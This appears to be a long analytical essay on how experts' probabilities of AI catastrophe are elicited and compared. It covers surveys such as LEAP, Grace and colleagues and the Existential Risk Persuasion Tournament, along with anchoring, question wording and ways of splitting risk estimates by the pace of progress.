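The invented likelihoods for 2, 3 and 5°C can illustrate this with two experts. An open-minded expert gives each value a third of the probability. A stubborn one gives 98% to 2°C and 1% to each of the others. Each expert's score is the average of the multiplied likelihoods (0.12, 0.90 and 0.09), weighted by that expert's prior. The open-minded expert scores 0.37 and the stubborn one 0.13, so their weights, equal at first, become 74% and 26%. Combining their updated probabilities with these weights gives 32% for 2°C, 62% for 3°C and 6% for 5°C.

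The stubborn expert still gives 2°C a probability of 92% but has lost half of their influence. Their remaining influence raises the pooled probability of 2°C to 32%, compared with 11% from the open-minded expert alone. In Marvel and Webb's own example, the evidence is much further from what the stubborn expert believes, and that expert's influence almost disappears. With this method, organisers can include someone like Expert 5 from the 1995 interviews without deciding beforehand whether such a person belongs on the panel.

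Its main weakness is that it asks experts for the beliefs they held before they saw the evidence. Climate scientists have been reading about the temperature record and the ice ages for years. An expert who has concluded from this evidence that ECS is 3°C may offer that as a prior. The organisers would count the same evidence twice, and would reward the expert as if they had predicted it. In the invented example, an expert who gave 98% to 3°C would end up with 70% of the weight, against 30% for the open-minded expert. Careful questions about single parameters, such as how feedbacks change in a cold climate, could reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

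The proposal also gives the organisers a lot of power, since they choose the models and decide how plausible each one is. But they would have to publish those choices, so a critic such as Lewis could change one and show how much the answer moved. Experts would supply the parts of the estimate, and the final number would be calculated from them, whereas in most surveys about AI catastrophe experts give the final number directly.

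## What probabilities of AI catastrophe do experts give, and how were they asked?

Morgan and Keith could compare 16 climate scientists because all 16 answered the same question about the same quantity, but AI experts have answered many different questions. In surveys from 2026, their median estimates run from 0.08%, for an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, to 25%, for human extinction or a permanent loss of power by 2100. The higher estimate is about 300 times the lower, but the two groups considered different events, deadlines and assumptions.

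### Two expert panels

The 0.08% comes from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. A disaster counts if AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

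| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Neither column is the panel's overall estimate. To get an overall estimate, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is and what to assume about the cases in between.

The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some forecasters gave AI a large share because they expected it to become so involved in every other danger that it would play a part in almost any catastrophe. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same disaster but disagree about whether AI had caused it.

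Saeri and colleagues set a much lower threshold for catastrophe and recruited people who work on AI risk. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university professors, government policymakers and risk managers from financial companies.

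The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 completed all three. Each expert rated only risks within their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the published probability of catastrophe is the average they gave to the top level. The highest probability, assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%, followed by concentration of power at 18%.

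The study did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 18 risks rated at 10% or more will cause a catastrophe by late 2030. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the same few disasters accounted for all of them, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. The categories do overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

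The LEAP question about a lesser event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, allows a rough comparison between the panels. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and a one-in-four chance that, if it happens, it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave each of several single risks a higher probability by late 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

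Part of the difference may come from the wording. Saeri and colleagues' experts could count intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy, and financial losses that build up over many incidents. These experts may also have been more worried to begin with. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for surveys about AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and that people rating their own field may be especially concerned about it. They describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, a loose standard that estimates of 2% and 20% would meet.

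### Safety specialists and other AI researchers

The 25% comes from a survey of people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026 the organisers asked them for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

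The question was not limited to AI, so extinction through nuclear war would count. It also combined two outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment, that respondents saw very differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought that permanent disempowerment had a significant chance of happening and might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' carefully considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no humans like us left alive. People who expect the same future can therefore give different probabilities because they read the question differently.

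Grace and colleagues surveyed a much broader group for the research organisation AI Impacts in October 2023. The 2,778 participants had all published in one of six leading AI venues. In one question, the researchers asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%. The medians for this and two similar questions were each 5% or 10%.

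These researchers qualified by publishing work on AI, regardless of what they thought of its dangers. People who attend a summit on existential security have usually already decided that the danger deserves a large part of their working life, and the organisers warn readers about this. This kind of selection is less of a problem in climate science, because few people go into AI safety believing that AI is safe, while someone can spend a career studying clouds without first believing that climate sensitivity is high.

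The way respondents are selected may greatly affect their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who chose to attend a discussion of AI risk at Harvard University. The survey used almost the same question as Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' median. The audience were not a panel of experts, and small changes to the question and two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap. Still, surveys that recruit people through their interest in AI risk are likely to produce high estimates.

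The specialists may still be right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, in which case the specialists' estimates deserve extra weight, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn the arguments. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could learn more by teaching the arguments to a random half of a group of AI experts and then surveying the whole group.

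Broad surveys have a selection problem too, because most people invited to take part don't respond. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across different kinds of researcher and found that most were similar. This is reassuring about the make-up of the sample, but within each group, the more worried people may still have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about the future of AI.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results "should be out soon". In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The answers to the 2023 survey predate most of the progress that the 2026 panels had seen.

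### Worries, thresholds and personal statements

Some researchers doubt that anyone should ask for probabilities. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had written recent papers on AI and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of the number invited. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Most respondents (87%) thought that the benefits of AI as a whole at least matched its risks.

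O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as if they had special access to the future, and for hiding the variety of their concerns behind a probability. They have a point about variety, since an answer of "5%" leaves out any concerns about jobs or misinformation. But their result is not evidence that researchers consider extinction very unlikely, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

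Grace and colleagues found both attitudes in a single survey. Respondents most often expressed substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information (86%). But 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task.

The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They put worries about alignment and control (whether AI systems will follow human intentions and stay under human control) in a separate category, with 4% of the answers. Some of those respondents may have had extinction in mind. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, says the answers are valuable for showing how researchers currently perceive risk, not for predicting the future. On that reading, the survey does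 not conflict with the probability estimates.

Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This gives some indication of how many are uneasy, but it cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe. One researcher might want to stop because of a 1% chance of extinction, while another might want to continue despite a 10% chance because they expect great benefits or fear that a rival country would carry on.

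The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 American national security specialists, most with government experience (*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). It combined risk and policy in one question. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed their threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Someone who would tolerate a 1% risk and sees a 2% risk gives the same answer as someone who would tolerate 20% and sees 40%. A government could therefore use the question to learn whether its advisers find the risk acceptable, but not how large they think it is.

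Individual researchers have also given figures in public. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, a figure he calls "ridiculously high". Others describe the risk in words. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The IPCC attaches minimum probabilities to words such as "likely", but nobody has done so for "meaningful".

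These statements are evidence that some people with inside knowledge of the technology are very worried, but they are poor evidence of how common that worry is, because a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% is unlikely to make the news.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, several kinds of forecasters answered the same questions. Grace and colleagues report that it included 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. The superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave a median of 3%. The specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and the general existential risk experts gave 4.75%.

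Karger and colleagues had participants exchange arguments over several months and rewarded persuasive ones, but neither side changed the other's view by much. Similarly, in 1982, the climate scientists who had found very low warming read a panel's criticism of their work and were not persuaded. In both cases, people still weighed the same arguments differently after seeing them.

The size of the gap is less certain than the medians suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median is 0.49% to 10%, which slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. The interval for the general existential risk experts, 1.9% to 14%, does not overlap the superforecasters', but it is based on only 15 people.

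Superforecasters were sceptical about extinction in 2022, but they do not give low probabilities on every question about AI. In the 2026 LEAP survey, they gave a 70% chance by 2050 to the lesser event that the experts put at 62%. Their record of accuracy comes from questions that resolved within a few years, so it is limited evidence of whether they or the AI experts were closer to the truth about 2100.

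### How much of the spread is disagreement?

The table lists the main surveys, with the event and deadline for each. It includes the UCL result because people often quote it alongside the others, although it measures something different.

| Source | Respondents and date | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI directly kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
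| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk, September–November 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, from a given risk | Late 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Summit on Existential Security | 59 attendees, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25% |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
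| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | AI experts and 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers, June–July 2024 | Whatever worries the respondent most | None | 3% named existential risk |

Differences between the questions LEAP put to the same respondents can account for most of the gap between 0.08% and 25%. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 raises the median from 0.08% to 2%. Assuming rapid progress raises it to 10%, and counting catastrophes from any cause raises it to 15%, which is more than half the summit's 25%.

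The two groups' similar figures don't show that they nearly agree, because different people were asked about different events. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would count under LEAP's question but not under the summit's, since humanity would survive and could recover. The summit's question would also cover a permanent AI takeover in which nobody died, which LEAP's would not. If the LEAP experts had answered the summit's question, their median might have been well below or well above 15%.

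The results also depend on which average a survey reports. The 1,321 AI researchers with a median of 5% had a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Saeri and colleagues published means, while most of the other surveys lead with medians, which explains part of the difference between their results. Unlike the median, which is the middle answer, the mean rises when a worried minority gives higher answers. That may suit a government that wants to know about bad outcomes, but it can also give a few careless answers a lot of influence.

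Researchers disagree even when they answer the same question. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything, 42% gave less than a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes and 38% gave at least 10%.

Climate scientists also disagreed a good deal about the worst cases. In Morgan and Keith's 1995 interviews, 16 experts gave the chance that climate sensitivity was above 4.5°C, and the middle half of their answers ran from about 4% to 17%, roughly a fourfold difference. These answers can be fairly compared with the AI estimates because both are probabilities of an extreme outcome, whereas the experts' ranges for warming are not.

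The summit's attendees disagreed about as much in relative terms. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, so the top was about 3.6 times the bottom. But ratios understate disagreement in groups that give high probabilities, because no answer can exceed 100%. In percentage points, the summit's range was 36 points wide, compared with about 13 for the climate scientists. Although the attendees were chosen partly for their shared concern, they disagreed about whether humanity was likely to survive the century.

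*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion about forecasts of advanced AI. Different definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement, but people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often still disagree widely about timing and risk. A standard question would make their answers comparable but probably wouldn't resolve most of this remaining disagreement.

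## Are the AI estimates anchored?

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that machines able to outperform people at every task would have "extremely bad" long-run effects. The median answer was 5% each time, even though between 2022 and 2023 the researchers moved forward by 13 years the date by which they gave such machines a 50% chance of existing. Readers who know the history of the climate sensitivity range may suspect that AI researchers are repeating a familiar number.

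AI Impacts' respondents face less pressure to stay near earlier estimates than IPCC authors did. IPCC authors began with the previous report's range and had to persuade colleagues to change it. The survey respondents answer alone, and nobody asks them to justify a departure from the last survey. A number can influence their answers only if they have seen it published or it appears in the survey itself.

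### Three medians of 5%

Grace and colleagues compare the three waves. Some answers changed a good deal while the 5% stayed the same.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of "extremely bad" outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of "extremely good" outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who want AI safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

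Because the survey question assumes that the machines will exist, researchers can forecast an earlier arrival without changing the 5%. Suppose a researcher who answers 5% expects any disaster to follow soon after the machines arrive, and sees an even chance that they arrive by 2060. The risk of disaster by 2060 is then about 2.5%. If the researcher later sees an even chance of arrival by 2047, the risk reaches about 2.5% by 2047, 13 years sooner, but the answer to the survey question is still 5%.

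An earlier date might still raise the 5%, because it leaves less time to make the machines safe. But in 2023 governments around the world also began to discuss AI regulation, and two open letters drew wide attention to the dangers. Some researchers may have thought the extra attention made up for the lost time.

The median can also stay the same while people's answers change. If few people choose a number between 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% as long as more than half of respondents answer at least 5% and fewer than half answer at least 10%. In 2022, 48% answered at least 10%, so the median was close to jumping to 10%. If the true share was 48%, another sample of the same size (559 people) would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of producing a median of 10%, and the 2023 result would then have looked like a sharp fall.

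The median did not fall in 2023, but the share of respondents answering at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Anchoring on a well-known figure of 5% could explain this, since it would pull high answers down. But respondents also gave less weight on average to extremely good outcomes, for which there was no well-known figure, so a general move away from extreme answers seems more likely.

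The respondents had changed too. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held much the same views as the rest. They also report that 27% of those who began the 2022 survey did not finish it, compared with 5% in 2023. If less worried people were more likely to give up in 2022, that year's figures were too high and the real fall was smaller than the surveys show.

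Five per cent is a natural answer for anyone who thinks a disaster is unlikely but cannot dismiss it, and other round medians in the same surveys have been just as steady. In all three waves, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of the machines' arrival, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within those two years was 10% each time, though the 30-year figure rose from 50% to 60%. Few people outside the field know these figures, so their steadiness suggests that a median can stay the same for years without a famous number to anchor it.

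### Who could have known the figure?

Researchers surveyed in 2016 could not have copied the 5% from an earlier wave, because theirs was the first. In 2019 another team put the same question to 524 researchers who had published at the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that the 2019 median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, which suggests that the 2016 result was at most a weak anchor.

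The figure became much better known after the 2023 respondents had answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines in January 2024 reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The respondents' invitation had linked to earlier surveys, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in October 2025, points out that the linked pages did not feature extinction prominently.

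Grace also reported results for respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They were the least likely to know the published figure, yet their median for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was also 5%. This is the best evidence that the surveys' 5% did not come from publicity. It does not show that respondents knew anything about the risk, because those who had barely considered it gave the same median as everyone else.

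The 2024 wave was the first after the headlines, but its results were still unpublished in October 2025. If the median was again 5% and more of the answers clustered there than before, the evidence of anchoring would be stronger.

### Four wordings of one question

AI Impacts also varies the wording of its questions. Each respondent to the 2023 survey answered the question about long-run effects and one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

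| What the question asked about | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" effects, assuming the machines exist | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The answers to the second and third questions are inconsistent. If people lose control of AI and it destroys humanity, then AI advances have destroyed humanity, so the third event cannot be more likely than the second. Yet the median answer to the third question was twice the median answer to the second, as it had been in 2022. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine, but the gap between the medians exaggerates the effect. The share of respondents answering at least 10% was 47% on the second question and 51% on the third, and the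 medians differed so much because that small increase crossed 50%.

The wording of questions about dates had a larger effect. AI Impacts gave some respondents fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. It gave others fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probabilities. The first group gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift still seems real, because even the second group expected such machines sooner than the 2022 respondents had. But the numbers in a question clearly affected the answers, even though the respondents were publishing AI researchers.

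The way people enter an answer may also affect it. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts ran what they called a "casual little survey" of arguments about AI risk. According to PulseAugur's summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, about 570 people took part, and the probabilities they gave depended significantly on whether they used a text box, a slider or buttons.

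### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The largest effect of this kind comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says his team recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both were between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

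The team then went back to these people, showed them the probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These medians were lower than the earlier ones by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

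Karger's team later removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Anchoring could explain this, but Karger suggests that they may instead have wanted to say the risk was very low and used the smallest number available. In that case, 2% and 1 in 30 million are both ways of saying "very unlikely" rather than real estimates, and the form of the question determines which one people use.

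The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which of them affected the answers. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader expected odds to lower the answers even with few examples, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another thought the examples had caused most of the difference.

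Nobody knows how far the result applies to experts. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but one reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter a great deal. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, his team had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

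Grace gives three reasons to doubt that AI researchers write 5% when they mean something like one in a million. Someone who wanted a tiny whole number would choose 0 or 1%. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, which are hard to interpret as attempts to express a tiny probability. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have probably met other examples of rare events, give similar or slightly higher answers. The first two reasons are strong, but the third is weaker because people who already consider the risk high have more reason to think about it.

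### Earlier estimates in the tournament's reading material

The tournament's organisers gave participants background material on AI risk that included seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. Critics have argued that the AI experts' final median of 3% reflects this list more than the experts' own judgment.

Participants first forecast in private, before they saw one another's arguments. The AI experts' median was then 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The experts' median was close to the most common figure on the list, as the critics would expect, but it moved away from that figure, to 3%, during months of discussion. The superforecasters had the same list and began at a tenth of its most common figure. Excluding two outliers, the AI experts' individual answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. If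 the list had strongly influenced participants, their answers should have been much closer together.

The list may still have influenced the forecasts less strongly. Without it, the superforecasters might have given 0.05% and the experts 15%. Because the list came with the question, even the private forecasts cannot show what participants would have answered if they had not seen it. The experts' later fall from 6% to 3% is also hard to interpret. Karger thinks persuasion or the news may have caused it. A reader of the institute's announcement also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the makeup of the group may have changed.

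Some participants openly used earlier estimates. Karger recalls an exchange in which an expert relied on the risk estimate in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster objected that this was only one philosopher's opinion. Deferring to an authority can be reasonable if the authority has good evidence, but if many experts defer to the same book, their answers amount to one opinion.

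One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable answer and did not want to go above it. A published estimate can therefore discourage people who privately think the risk is higher from saying so. Climate interviewers keep experts' answers anonymous partly to avoid this kind of reluctance.

### Figures that prominent people repeat

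In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger posted that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years. His estimate reached a large audience through reports such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

Several other well-known estimates start at or near the same number. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and around 20% from Elon Musk. These figures are not all for the same event. Hubinger meant the death of every human within ten years, while Amodei meant a catastrophic outcome, which is broader. A broader event with more time to happen should get a higher probability, so careful estimates of such different events would probably differ more. The figures may be similar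 because people have heard one another's estimates, or because "10% or more" has become the usual way to express serious alarm. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

People also change what figures mean as they repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly, then describes his estimate as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. The estimate covers the decade from September 2026, which ends in 2036. The headlines of January 2024 turned a 5% chance of extinction or something comparably bad into a 5% chance of extinction. Van der Sluijs and colleagues found that the climate range also stayed the same while its definition changed.

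No widely known study has measured how much these personal estimates influence experts. Hubinger's remark cannot have affected the main surveys of AI risk, because the latest, the ninth wave of LEAP, ended in June 2026, before he made it. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask the same panel the same questions again and compare members who had seen the remark with members who had not. But those who had seen it would tend to follow AI news more closely, and other news from that summer could also have changed their answers, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of his number.

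### How to test for anchoring

An experiment could isolate the effect of anchoring. Survey organisers would randomly divide AI researchers into groups and show each group a different figure before asking for the probability of an AI catastrophe. A control group would see no figure. The figures could be 0.38%, 5% and 25%, which are medians from earlier surveys on broadly similar questions.

If the group that saw 25% gave higher answers than the group that saw 0.38%, the figures must have influenced them. But the researchers might reasonably have treated the figures as evidence, so another group should see an obviously irrelevant number, such as one drawn at random. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune demonstration, about 36% of the difference between the two random numbers carried over into the median answers. If random numbers also moved AI researchers' answers, that would be anchoring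 in the strict sense, whereas if only the real medians did, the researchers were deferring to other people's judgment. Either way, repeated surveys would contain less independent information than they seem to.

The organisers should compare the share of each group that answers at least 10%, because the median can stay at 5% even when many of the answers change. With about 400 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a share of 38% and one of 48%. AI Impacts' 2023 survey was large enough for several groups of that size.

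The organisers of tournaments and panels could also collect a first estimate before they show participants any reading material, and publish it next to the final one. This would not remove the influence of figures that experts already know, so the organisers could add a question of similar difficulty that has no published estimate. Morgan and Keith's question about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator is a rough model. If AI experts agreed much more on the familiar question than on the unfamiliar one, that would be some evidence of anchoring.

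Researchers need four randomly assigned groups to separate the effect of odds from the effect of examples. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds. Within each pair, one group would see rare events, such as death by lightning, and the other would see common ones, such as a coin landing on tails. The examples would be responsible if only the groups that saw rare events gave lower answers, and the format would be responsible if both groups that used odds did. If AI experts gave roughly the same probability in all four groups, their estimates would deserve more trust than the public's, whatever figures they had read beforehand.

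None of this would show which answer is closest to the truth. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov is leading a project that might help. It tests ways of asking about rare events whose true frequency is known, such as deaths from bee stings. Early results from a few hundred people suggest that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. A format that works well for bee stings would be a sensible choice for questions about AI, but it might not work for an event that, unlike a death from a bee sting, has never happened.

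## What should experts be asked about AI risk?

A better questionnaire won't help if experts have nothing to base their answers on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to forecasts of human extinction from AI, which have neither similar past events nor an accepted theory behind them. Existing comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people don't help predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

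Climate scientists had no second Earth to experiment on, but they shared a theory of the planet's energy balance, even when they disagreed about clouds. AI developers have no equivalent theory. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) explains that developers grow AI systems from data and computing power instead of assembling them from parts that people designed, so they lack a complete blueprint from which to predict what a system will do.

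A good track record doesn't show whom to believe. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%, that forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that revealing the difference could take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

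In a comment on their essay, a reader raises the further problem that people respond to danger. If astronomers were sure they could deflect any large asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but only because somebody had prepared. Analysts avoid this problem by calculating the asteroid risk without human action, and climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because it is unrealistic to imagine AI growing more capable while nobody works on control. Companies make their systems more controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. Publishing a risk estimate can also prompt some of this work.

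These objections are strong against a single figure for extinction by 2100, but weaker against narrower questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because such events happen often enough to test the forecasters. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity by results in graduate exams, a definition they thought too weak to matter for policy.

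### Separating danger from the pace of progress

ECS measures the warming from an assumed doubling of carbon dioxide, so climate scientists can revise their estimates of it without predicting what any government will do. Questions about AI can similarly be divided into how dangerous AI would be at a given level of capability, how soon it will reach that level, and how people will respond.

The Forecasting Research Institute goes part of the way with LEAP, whose median expert put the chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In a simplified world with only these two scenarios, the overall risk is

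(chance of rapid progress × 10%) + (chance of slow progress × 2%)

An expert might put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. If they see a 25% chance of rapid progress, their overall estimate is 2.5% + 1.5%, or 4%. If a year of striking new AI systems raises that chance to 75%, the estimate becomes 7.5% + 0.5%, or 8%. It has doubled, although the expert has not changed their mind about how dangerous either kind of progress would be. A newspaper that printed only the totals could easily report that experts now think AI is twice as dangerous.

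A total can also hide changes. Suppose the chance of rapid progress rises from 25% to 75%, but safety research halves the risk in both scenarios, to 1% and 5%. The total is 0.25% + 3.75%, which is still 4%. The expert has changed every part of the estimate, but a survey that collected only totals would show no change.

Medians do not combine exactly as one person's probabilities do. Three invented experts show why:

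| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Expert B | 25% | 8% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Expert C | 75% | 1% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Median | 25% | 2% | 10% | 5.8% |

Combining the three medians gives 4%, but the median of the experts' own totals is 5.8%. Organisers should therefore ask every expert to estimate every part, and calculate each expert's total before taking the median.

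The division is less clean than in climate science. ECS is the same whether carbon dioxide takes 70 years to double or 200, but a given level of AI capability may be more dangerous if it arrives quickly. LEAP's forecasters, optimists and pessimists alike, wrote that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Their 10% is therefore partly a forecast of how well people will adapt. LEAP's scenarios also describe progress only up to 2030, so the 2% for slow progress includes the risk from AI speeding up later. It might be better to ask experts for the risk over the 20 years after AI reaches a given capability. Even then, AI capability has no agreed unit, whereas carbon dioxide does.

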